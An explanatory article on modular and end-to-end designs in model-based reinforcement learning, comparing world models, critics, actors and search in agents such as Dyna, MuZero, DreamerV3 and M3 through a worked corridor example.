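# Modular architectures in model-based reinforcement learning: separate actors, critics, world models, rewards and search

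## The parts of a model-based agent and what passes between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring higher numerical rewards, without being shown the right answers. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also has a model of its surroundings, so it can compute the likely result of an action before taking it. Engineers often build such programs from separate parts for predicting, scoring and choosing. They can also train one large network to do the whole job, and many systems fall between these two designs.

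### States, actions, rewards and return

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, which is a single number. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final state.

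*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Real agents rarely observe such a state directly. For example, a single video frame of a racing car shows the car's position but not its speed, so the agent has to build a usable state from its observations.

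What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For example, suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. An agent that starts in cell 2 and walks right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Walking right gives a return of 0.9 from cell 3 and 1 from cell 4. Without the discount, the return from all three cells would be 1, and a longer route to cell 5 would earn as much as the direct one.

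### The five parts

The world model takes a state and an action and outputs the next state, or probabilities over several possible next states. It may be a trained network or a hand-written program, such as the rules of chess. Moerland and colleagues define a model by the reversible access it gives to the environment's dynamics. An agent that actually steps left from cell 3 has to continue from cell 2. With a model, it can compute the result of stepping left, then return to cell 3 and compute the result of stepping right.

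The reward function gives a number for what has just happened. In the standard setting it belongs to the environment, and the agent cannot change it. But a simulated step in a world model produces no reward from the environment, so an agent that plans needs its own version of the reward function, either hand-written or learned. Moerland and colleagues count this version as technically part of the model, and usually the easier part to learn, since it adds only one number to the prediction. It still helps to treat the two separately, because the world model predicts what will happen and the reward function scores it.

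The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of the return from a state onwards. Its output can differ sharply from the reward. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a reward of 0, yet cell 4 has a value of 1. The correct values also depend on how the agent behaves. The values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are for an agent that always walks right. For one that chooses its direction by a fair coin flip at every step, they would be about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67.

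Either the actor or search can choose the agent's action. The actor, also called the policy, is a network that maps a state to action probabilities in one pass. Search is slower. It tries out action sequences in the world model, adds up the discounted rewards along each, adds the critic's estimate for the final state, and returns the first action of the best sequence. Some agents have only an actor, some have only search, and some use the actor's probabilities to decide which sequences to search first.

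| Part | Takes in | Gives out | At cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a state and an action | the next state | left: cell 2; right: cell 4 |
| Reward function | a state, an action and the next state | one number for that step | 0 for either move |
| Critic | a state | the expected return from there | 0.81 for cell 2; 1 for cell 4 |
| Actor | a state | a probability for each action | after training, nearly all on right |
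| Search | a state, plus the outputs of the other parts | an action | right |

The search scores each step by adding the reward to the discounted value of the next cell, then picks the step with the highest score. A step left scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and a step right scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Searching two steps deep leads to the same choice but takes more computation. Two steps right end in cell 5 and score 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, with no need for the critic, because the episode is over. One step each way, in either order, leads back to cell 3 and scores 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. Two steps left end in cell 1 and score 0. A slightly deeper search therefore makes the critic redundant in a corridor this short. In chess, a search can seldom reach the end of the game, so the critic has to estimate the value of everything beyond the last position the search examines.

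### One turn of the loop

So far the agent has known which cell it was in. If it has only a camera, the full loop starts with an image made of thousands of pixels. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the image into a latent state, a short vector of numbers that represents the situation. Training, not an engineer, determines what each number stands for. From the latent state for cell 3, the world model predicts one latent state for a step left and another for a step right. The reward function and the critic score the two predictions at 0.729 and 0.9, as before. The search or the actor chooses right, the agent moves, and the camera captures a new image. The agent then learns from the difference between what its parts predicted and what happened.

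*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) shows how much the encoding matters, using an agent that plays a car-racing video game. The encoder turned each frame into 32 numbers. A second network kept a running summary of the past and used it, along with the current 32 numbers and the action, to predict the next 32. A very small actor, which the paper calls the controller, used the 32 numbers and the summary to set the steering, accelerator and brake. With the 32 numbers alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and averaged 632 points over 100 trials. A somewhat larger controller raised that to 788. With the summary added, the original small controller averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. None of these versions used search, and the world model helped only by giving the controller better inputs.

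Most learning in such agents is gradient training. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers define a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output was, and the backpropagation algorithm computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. When one network's output feeds into a second network, designers can choose whether backpropagation runs through both, which lets the second network's errors also change the first network's weights.

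A single move in the corridor produces a different training signal for each learned part. Suppose a half-trained critic outputs 0.5 for cell 3 and, correctly, 1 for cell 4. The agent steps right from cell 3 and receives a reward of 0. The critic's new target for cell 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so its estimate was 0.4 too low. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises to 0.54. The same positive error raises the actor's probability of stepping right from cell 3. The world model's loss compares its predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image, and a learned reward function's loss compares its predicted reward with the 0 received. The search usually has no weights of its own, so it improves only as the parts it relies on improve.

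Not every part has to be trained with gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber used backpropagation to train the encoder and the memory network, which together have about 4.8 million weights. They then trained the controller's 867 weights with an evolution strategy, which tests many slightly different controllers and shifts the weights towards those that score best.

### With and without a model

An agent without a world model, or the search that depends on it, is model-free. Its critic still outputs 0.81 for cell 2 and 1 for cell 4, but the agent can't tell which of those cells "left" or "right" leads to. It therefore needs an actor, or a critic that scores pairs of states and actions, such as 0.729 for left from cell 3 and 0.9 for right. Each of these scores reflects both where the move leads and how good that outcome is, without separating the two.

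Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, sums up the model-based approach with the question "what will happen if I do x?", and adds that the line between model-based and model-free methods can blur in practice. Moerland and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the algorithm uses a model, known or learned, and whether it stores a global solution, meaning an actor or critic that covers all states. A classical planner, by contrast, works out a plan for the present state and then discards it. Model-based reinforcement learning has both a model and a global solution, while model-free learning has only the latter. On this definition, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is model-based even though people supplied its model in the form of the rules.

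The main advantage of a model is that the agent needs less real experience. Janner reports that his group's method matched the best model-free algorithms on a set of continuous control benchmarks, often with a tenth of the data. The main drawback is compounding error. A model that predicts one step well can be badly wrong over hundreds, because each prediction starts from the previous one's errors. Janner's method therefore runs the model only for short stretches, starting from states the agent has visited.

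### Dyna and its descendants

Richard Sutton introduced the Dyna architecture at the start of the 1990s. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a version with an actor, a critic and a world model that also predicts rewards, each with its own learning process. A switch connects the actor to either the real world or the world model. On each pass, the agent first decides whether the experience will be real or hypothetical. It then takes a state (the current one, if the experience is real), picks an action with the actor, and gets a next state and a reward from the real world or the world model, depending on the switch. The agent updates the critic and the actor in the same way in both cases. If the experience is real, it also updates the world model.

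Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward of 1 at the goal, and varied the number of hypothetical steps per real step. With no hypothetical steps, the agent is model-free, and it improved slowly. Halfway through its second trip, it had learned only the last step of the route. With 100 hypothetical steps, it had worked out a policy for much of the maze by the same point, and it generally found the best path by its fourth trip. The agent needs fewer trips through the maze, but it has to compute 100 hypothetical steps for every real one.

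Sutton also changed the maze partway through. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the original Dyna agent received almost no reward for the rest of the run, while two variants that stored a value for each state-action pair found the new route after about 800 steps. When he left the old path open and added a shortcut, the only agent to find it was a variant with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The other agents missed the shortcut because their world models still described the old maze, where their route was a good one. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward while the maze stayed the same. Sutton acknowledges that the mazes were small enough for tables and that the agent always knew exactly where it was.

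Dyna plans in the background. Its actor responds to each situation without stopping to plan, as Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) makes explicit. One line of later work kept this pattern but replaced the tables with learned simulators. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a shooting game entirely inside a learned simulator, then transferred it to the real game. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) dates his first pairing of a recurrent controller with a recurrent world model to 1990. The Dreamer agents, which also train on simulated sequences, merged the encoder and the memory network into one jointly trained component, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Another line of work searches when choosing each action. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined search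 with a trained actor and critic, and used the hand-written rules of the game as their world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which learned its world model and still matched AlphaZero at all three board games.

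## What makes an agent modular or end-to-end

Engineers usually call an agent modular if it has separate parts, and end-to-end if a single training signal shapes all of its weights. Many agents don't fit neatly into either category. Some have separate networks that train on one combined loss, and others have separately trained networks that exchange numbers with no meaning outside that agent. The word "modular" covers four properties: separate weights, separate training signals, a fixed interface, and replaceable parts. Most agents have only some of them.

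### Four properties

Two parts have separate weights if no weight belongs to both. AlphaZero's actor and critic share weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A weight change that improves the estimate can therefore shift the move probabilities too. By contrast, the controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent shares no weights with the encoder or the memory network.

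Modules with separate weights can still share a training signal, because backpropagation can carry a critic's error back into the encoder that feeds it. A stop-gradient blocks the error at that boundary but still lets the encoder's output through. Ha and Schmidhuber got the same effect by training the parts of their agent in sequence. They recorded 10,000 runs of random driving and trained the encoder to compress and rebuild the frames. They then trained the memory network on the trained encoder's codes, and finally the controller on the game's score, so the reward signal reached only the controller. They note that the encoder and the memory network could in principle train together, but they found separate training more practical, which took under an hour per network on one graphics processor.

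AlphaZero combines its signals in a single loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result (−1, 0 or +1), and v is the critic's estimate of it. The sum runs over all moves a, where p(a) is the actor's probability for a move and π(a) is the probability that the search gave it. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Each training step changes one shared set of weights to reduce the critic's and actor's errors together.

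The interface is what one part passes to another. Its meaning is fixed if people define it before training and training cannot change it. AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, and engineers decided what each grid stands for, such as the location of one side's pawns or the right to castle. The network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, also in a set order. Rewards have a fixed meaning too, since the environment sets them.

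The numbers in a latent state have no fixed meaning. If Ha and Schmidhuber retrained their encoder from new random weights, the number that once tracked a bend in the road might track something else, or that information might be spread over several numbers. The old controller would then steer badly, even though the new encoder still produced 32 numbers per frame.

A part is replaceable if the agent still works after engineers swap that part without retraining the rest. A fixed interface makes the swap possible but doesn't ensure that the agent will still work. Suppose that, after training, engineers move the reward in the previous section's corridor from cell 5 to cell 1 and replace only the reward function. The world model is still correct, because a step left from cell 3 still leads to cell 2. But the critic still outputs 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 2, 3 and 4, which were the right values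 for the old reward.

A search one step deep now scores a step left from cell 3 at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and a step right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent goes right. From cell 4, a step right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a step left scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent returns to cell 3 and keeps moving between the two cells forever. A search two steps deep finds the new reward, because it scores two steps left from cell 3 at 0.9, one step each way at 0.729, and two steps right at 0. So engineers can replace the reward function alone if the search reaches far enough, but not if the agent depends on its old critic or actor.

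The amount of search is often easy to change after training. AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per move, or about 40 milliseconds in chess. In its match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it had a minute per move and lost none of the 100 games. MuZero trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds. It still matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, when both searched for up to 10 seconds. On Atari video games, more search helped MuZero only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, twice the number used in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate on Atari. With a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the actor alone, MuZero still played the Atari games well.

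### Modular code is a separate matter

Programmers often split an agent's code into classes, which are named, reusable units. The documentation of PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, lists separate classes for the image encoder, memory network and actor of the Dreamer agents. It also lists separate classes for the critics and the planner of TD-MPC2, a different model-based agent. A programmer can replace an encoder class by editing a few lines.

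Separate modules in the code are weak evidence that the trained agent is modular. The Dreamer agents train their encoder and memory network jointly, so the memory network's weights suit that particular encoder's outputs. If someone swapped in the encoder from another trained Dreamer agent, the program would run without an error message, but its predictions would most likely be useless. Conversely, someone could write AlphaZero as a single file, and the rules of chess would still be a separate part that training doesn't change.

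### Five agents compared

The table below applies the four properties to AlphaZero, Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent, MuZero, the agent in *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and PPO. The *M3* agent turns all its observations into tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed list. Its world model predicts the next tokens, and its controller contains an actor and a critic. PPO is a model-free method that adjusts an actor directly. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) uses PPO as its example of an agent that is not modular at all.

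| Agent | Separate weights | Separate training signals | Fixed interface | Replaceable after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No for actor and critic; rules and search have no weights | No for actor and critic | Yes: board positions, moves and results | Amount of search |
| World Models, car racing | Yes: encoder, memory network and controller | Yes | No: latent state | Controller, but not encoder |
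| MuZero | Partly: three networks, with actor and critic in one | No: one combined loss | No for latent state; yes for reward | Amount of search |
| M3 | Yes: tokenisers, world model and controller | Yes | Partly: depends on the type of observation | Controller, but not image tokeniser |
| PPO (actor only) | No: one network for all actions | No | None inside the network | Nothing smaller than the network |

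The search entries in the last column are based on the tests above. The others are inferred from which parts depend on which. For example, a new controller for the racing car can learn to use the existing codes, but a new encoder would change the codes that both the memory network and the controller rely on.

An agent can have both fixed and learned interfaces, as M3 does. It converts continuous measurements, such as a simulated robot's joint angles, into tokens by a fixed formula, so a given token always stands for the same range of readings. For images it uses a learned tokeniser, so training determines what the tokens stand for. M3 repeatedly collects data, then updates the tokenisers, the world model and the controller, each with its own loss. The controller learns only from sequences that the world model generates.

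Cohen and colleagues argue that modular systems are easier to develop, evaluate and scale because people can work on each module independently. They report that M3 was the first world-model agent without planning to reach a human-level median score on Atari 100K, which has 26 games and allows about two hours of play on each. It scored above human level on 13 of them. An agent with separately trained modules can therefore perform well, although we can't tell from these scores whether separate training is the reason.

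### A formal test of independent learning

Chang and colleagues wanted a precise way to tell whether a learning algorithm can change one part of an agent without disturbing the others. They give the example of a kitchen where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, only the cook who adds it should work differently. An algorithm that changed all three cooks' habits after every complaint would spoil skills unrelated to the problem.

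Their definition uses algorithmic independence. Suppose that a string of symbols describes each update to an agent's weights. Two strings are algorithmically independent if having one of them does not help anyone to write a shorter program that outputs the other. Chang and colleagues require this of the updates, given everything already on record, namely the weights before the update and what happened in the episode. In symbols:

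I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

Here δ₁ to δ_T are the updates from steps 1 to T, x is the record of the episode, f is the parts before the update, and I is the information the updates share. The equation holds up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. The parts must also be independent at the start of training, which rules out shared weights.

No program can compute I in general, so Chang and colleagues derive a check that can be done by inspection. They draw the learning algorithm as a diagram, with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The algorithm fails the check if any quantity outside the record affects two updates. The check needs no training run, because it concerns only how the algorithm computes its updates.

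The parts in this analysis are smaller than those in the table. Each is a function that scores one action, and a separate rule chooses an action from the scores. Chang and colleagues do not test dividing an agent into a world model, a critic and an actor.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and all of them fail the check. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the algorithm divides by a total over all the actions, and that total affects every update. Suppose an actor gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first one turns out well. With the usual softmax formula for turning scores into probabilities, training changes the three scores in the proportions +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. These changes always sum to zero, so any two of them determine the third.

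One-step temporal-difference methods learn a value for each action and update only the value of the action the agent took. After the agent steps right from cell 3 of the corridor, such a method compares its value for that move with the reward plus the discounted highest value in cell 4. The highest value in cell 4 is a hidden quantity, but it affects only this one update, so the method passes the test. Methods that add up rewards over several steps fail because the same sum enters the updates for several moves.

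The one-step methods pass only if no two different states in an episode lead to the same next state. An agent that walks from cell 4 to cell 3, on to cell 2 and back to cell 3 breaks this condition, because cells 4 and 2 both lead to cell 3 and both moves use the best score there. Chang and colleagues set such loops aside as special cases, which is a considerable restriction because loops will be common wherever an agent can retrace its steps.

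Passing the check is also not enough if the scoring functions share weights. DQN, an Atari-playing agent, is therefore not fully modular, because a single network scores every action. A table with a separate column of values for each action meets the requirement. Chang and colleagues knew of only one neural-network method that does, the cloned Vickrey society (CVS). It gives each action its own scoring function, which bids for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the discounted top bid in the next state. Under these rules, the best bid for each action is its true value. Other one-step methods would qualify if engineers gave each action a separate network.

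### What the transfer experiments found

Chang and colleagues then tested whether this kind of modularity helps an agent adapt. They compared CVS with PPO and with PPOF, a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action but still has linked updates. The agents first learned small tasks with two or three decisions in a row. Chang and colleagues then changed the effect of one action so that a single decision in the best sequence had to change.

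CVS adapted faster than both alternatives in all nine changed tasks, although it had learned the original tasks at a similar speed. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions had to change. In that task, CVS was 13.9 times as efficient as PPO, while PPOF unlearned the two earlier decisions, which were still correct, and had to relearn them.

Another experiment measured forgetting by having the agents learn one task, switch to a second task with different best actions, and then return to the first. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO. But PPOF relearned it about as fast as CVS, so separate weights seem to have been enough to prevent most of the forgetting. Separate weights were not enough in the nine changed tasks, where PPOF consistently lagged behind CVS.

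Independent updates are a plausible explanation for that lag, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. CVS learns action values and chooses actions by auction, while PPOF learns action probabilities and samples from them. Either difference could affect how fast an agent adapts. The theory also covers only one update at a time. Over many updates, each scoring function learns from situations that the others helped create, and Chang and colleagues accept that even the parts of CVS then come to depend on one another.

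### Parts that learn at the same time

This kind of dependence can stop an agent from learning at all. Glasmachers demonstrated this in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) with a robot on a small grid. The robot must commit to five actions in advance, each of them a step forward, a left turn, a right turn or a wait. It can be in 24 states, counting both position and direction. The goal gives a reward of +10, a pit gives −10, and a laser or a wait gives −1. Of the 1,024 possible plans, 25 reach the goal.

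The agent has two learned parts. A world model predicts the next state and the reward, and an action selector holds a set of probabilities for each of the five actions. Before each episode, the agent runs the world model five steps ahead and adds up the predicted rewards. Backpropagation then adjusts the selector to increase that total. The robot carries out a plan on the real grid, and the agent uses the observed states and rewards to correct the world model.

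Trained alone, the world model reliably learns the grid from random actions, and the selector reliably learns the best plan from an accurate world model. When Glasmachers trained both from scratch at the same time, the agent succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it soon learned to just turn on the spot, which avoids every penalty but never reaches the goal. On slightly more complex tasks, training almost always failed.

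Glasmachers calls this end-to-end training, yet the agent has three of the four properties. Its parts have separate weights, and they exchange states and rewards with a fixed meaning. They also have separate training signals, since the selector learns from predicted rewards and the world model from real observations. But the parts interfere with each other through the data, because the selector's choices determine which areas of the grid the world model learns about, and the world model's predictions determine which actions the selector favours. If moving forward looks bad early on, the robot stops doing it, and the world model never receives the observations that would correct the mistake.

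Glasmachers's remedy is to train the world model first, on random actions, and then the selector. This works on a task with 24 states, but random actions would rarely reach the important parts of a large environment. Glasmachers acknowledges this, calls the task a toy and does not claim a general alternative to end-to-end training.

A second set of experiments did send one error signal through every part. Glasmachers chained together small networks, each of which only had to copy one of ten symbols from its input to its output. One network learned this easily, but each additional network made training take roughly ten times as long. With five in the chain, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within the limit of a billion gradient computations. Glasmachers also placed the copying networks after an image classifier that recognised about 99.3% of handwritten digits on its own. With four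 of them attached, even the classifier learned nothing. The error signal reaching each network had to pass through all the later ones, and while those were untrained it did not point in a useful direction.

These chains are unusually hard to train because every copying network squeezes its input through only four numbers, and Glasmachers calls the test problems "somewhat contrived". MuZero is a strong counterexample to any general rule against training networks together. Its three networks are trained jointly on one combined loss, and it set a new record on Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues also note that if the encoder and world model are trained separately, without a signal from planning, they cannot adapt to improve it, and their errors may compound.

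Sutton's Dyna agents show that an agent's parts can learn at the same time and remain loosely coupled. The actor and the critic learned partly from the world model's hypothetical steps, but their errors never changed the world model. Sutton's maze had no penalties, so standing still was never safer than moving, which may be why Dyna didn't get stuck as Glasmachers's robot did.

Dyna's parts still affected one another through the data, which is why only the agent with a bonus for long-untried actions found Sutton's shortcut. M3 uses a similar bonus. Four small output networks each predict the next observation, and the controller earns extra reward when their predictions disagree. A stop-gradient keeps these networks' errors from changing the main body of the world model, but their disagreements influence where the controller goes, and so which data the world model learns from next.

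## The world model and what it is trained to predict

A world model's loss determines what information its latent state must carry and how much of that information depends on the agent's goal. Suppose the camera in the five-cell corridor also films a lamp that flickers at random and has no effect on the reward. A model trained to reconstruct each image from its latent state has to record whether the lamp is on, while a model trained only to predict rewards and values can leave the lamp out. If the task then changes so that reaching cell 5 earns a reward only while the lamp is on, the first model already holds the information for the new task, but engineers would have to retrain the second.

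A world model can also learn to predict the outputs of the agent's encoder without reconstructing images. Alternatively, the model can be a program whose code defines what its states mean.

### Predicting observations

DreamerV3, the third of the Dreamer agents, has a world model that learns by reconstructing what the agent observes. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran the agent on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a sequence of easier tasks.

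Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a memory h and a code z. At time step t, with image x, action a, reward r and a flag c that shows whether the episode continues, the parts are:

- Memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Encoder: z_t ∼ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑ_t ∼ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- Reward, continuation and image predictors: r̂_t, ĉ_t and x̂_t, each ∼ p(· | h_t, z_t)

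The symbol ∼ means "drawn at random from", and a hat marks a prediction. When the agent steps right from cell 3, the memory network combines the old memory, the old code and the action into h_t. The dynamics predictor uses h_t alone to give probabilities for the next code, while the encoder uses both h_t and the new image. A simulated sequence has no new images, so the model continues from the predicted code ẑ_t.

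The loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is high when the model gave a low probability to the image, reward or flag that occurred. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities p are from the encoder's q and is zero when they match. The stop-gradient, sg, determines whether the predictor or the encoder is updated. L_dyn moves the predictor towards the encoder, and L_rep moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the codes easier to predict. Too strong a pull on the encoder would be harmful, because the most predictable code is one that never changes and carries no information. L_rep therefore has a weight of only 0.1, and both terms stop having any effect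 once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

Before the image arrives, the predictor can do no better than give the lamp a 0.5 probability of being on. If the encoder then gives "on" a probability of 0.99, the divergence is about 0.64 nats, which is below the threshold. With only one lamp, the divergence term therefore does not favor a simpler code, while the image term favors keeping the lamp's state in the code. Two such lamps would bring the divergence to 1.27 nats, which is above the threshold, so the divergence term would start to favor a simpler code.

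Most of this loss has nothing to do with the agent's goal, but redrawing images still biases the model towards things that cover many pixels. DreamerV2, the previous version, did badly at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is because a model can leave out the ball and still redraw the screen almost perfectly.

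### Cutting the image and reward signals

DreamerV2 allows a fairly clean test of which signals matter for training the world model, because its actor and critic never change the world model's weights. The task affects those weights directly only through the reward predictor's gradients. Hafner and colleagues blocked the gradients from either the reward predictor or the image predictor before they reached the latent state.

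Both versions were tested on 55 Atari games, and a difference of under 5% counted as a tie. Stopping the reward gradients helped on 15 games, hurt on 22 and tied on 18. Stopping the image gradients helped on 3, hurt on 51 and tied on 1.

| DreamerV2 version | Median score (professional gamer = 1) | Average share of the human world record, capped at 1 per game |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients | 1.64 | 0.25 |
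| No reward gradients | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The mean relative to the gamer, however, fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without reward gradients. A few games in which the gamer scored poorly dominate that figure, so the median and the capped average are better guides. On those measures, the actor and critic performed about as well with a latent state learned without reward gradients as with the original. Hafner and colleagues suggest that such a state may even generalise better to situations in which the agent has not yet earned rewards.

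The goal still had an indirect influence, because the actor's choices determined which images the world model learned from.

The collapse without image gradients probably happens because the reward carries much less information than the image. Each frame supplies 4,096 pixel values, while the reward is a single number and often zero. In DreamerV3, errors in predicted values also shape the latent state, so Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value gradients together in one version and the reconstruction gradients in another. Across 14 varied tasks, performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. They point out that future versions could therefore pretrain the world model on data without rewards.

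A world model can perform well without predicting images. MuZero doesn't predict them, and a version of it scored a median of 731% of human level on Atari after 200 million frames. But MuZero has richer targets than DreamerV2 had without image gradients, when its latent state had little to learn from except rewards and episode endings. The comparison is loose because the test conditions differed and MuZero used about eight times as much computing time.

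### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's world model starts from the observations o₁ to o_t and then runs forward through hypothetical actions:

- Representation function: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)
- Dynamics function: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)
- Prediction function: p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The superscript k counts hypothetical steps. The representation function is the encoder, and the dynamics function gives the next latent state and a reward. The prediction function contains the actor and the critic, which output the action probabilities p and the value v.

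To train these functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point and feeds the next K recorded actions through the dynamics function. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. The loss compares the outputs at each step with what happened in the game:

l = Σ_{k=0…K} [l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k)] + c‖θ‖²

The last term and the symbols π and z have the same roles as in AlphaZero's loss. In Atari, however, z is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The new target, u, is the reward the agent received.

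No term in the loss compares s^k with the real state or with an encoding of the later image, so the latent state can take any form that leads to the right rewards, values and action probabilities. All three depend on the agent's goal, since values are sums of rewards and the search favours actions with high values. If engineers changed the reward function, every target would change, and the old latent states might lack information that the new targets require.

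### When two models count as equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what such a model has to get right. It builds on the Bellman operator, which is the one-step calculation from the corridor in general form:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

From state s, policy π picks an action A that leads to a next state S′. The Bellman operator gives the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of S′ under a function v. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if the operator gives the same result under both models for every π in Π and every v in V.

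A value-equivalent model can predict the wrong next state. In the corridor, a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, which has a value of 0.81. A model could instead predict that the step leaves the agent in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and moves it to cell 1 with probability 0.1. The expected value of the next state would still be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, so the step would still score 0.729, and the mistake would not show up under any policy with those values.

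If engineers move the reward to cell 1, cell 2 then has a value of 1, so the correct score for the step is 0.9. The false model was adequate for the original goal, but for the new one it gives an incorrect score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.829.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but not enlarge it. A model that is equivalent for all policies and all functions must be the true one. They also show that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of equivalent transition models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions.

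The corridor has five states and two actions, so a transition model has 40 free numbers. "Always left" and "always right" are two independent policies. With both policies, each extra function lowers the limit by 10, and five functions lower it to zero, so only the true model remains. With "always right" alone, the limit never falls below 25, because that policy never steps left and so can't test the model's predictions for that action.

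The theory also supports ignoring irrelevant detail. Grimm and colleagues show that when a network is too small to represent the environment exactly, training it to predict state transitions as accurately as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that it could represent. For example, the network might use up its capacity on the lamp and get the walls wrong.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extended the idea from single steps to whole value functions, so that a model only has to give the correct long-run values for a set of policies. It also showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper limit on a model's error in those values. But MuZero trains only on games that its own past policies played, so the theory doesn't establish how well its model handles other policies.

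### How accurate MuZero's model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this directly. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. They saved copies of each agent during training. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, the setting for which MuZero was designed.

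The value error is the gap between two sums of discounted rewards over the same sequence of actions, one from the real environment and the other from the learned model. This calculation does not use the critic.

They first tested each model on the policy that had gathered its data, which should be the easiest case. Even here, the models were not fully value equivalent. Their errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the 10 steps used in training (5 for Breakout).

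He et al. next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agent tried fewer alternatives over time.

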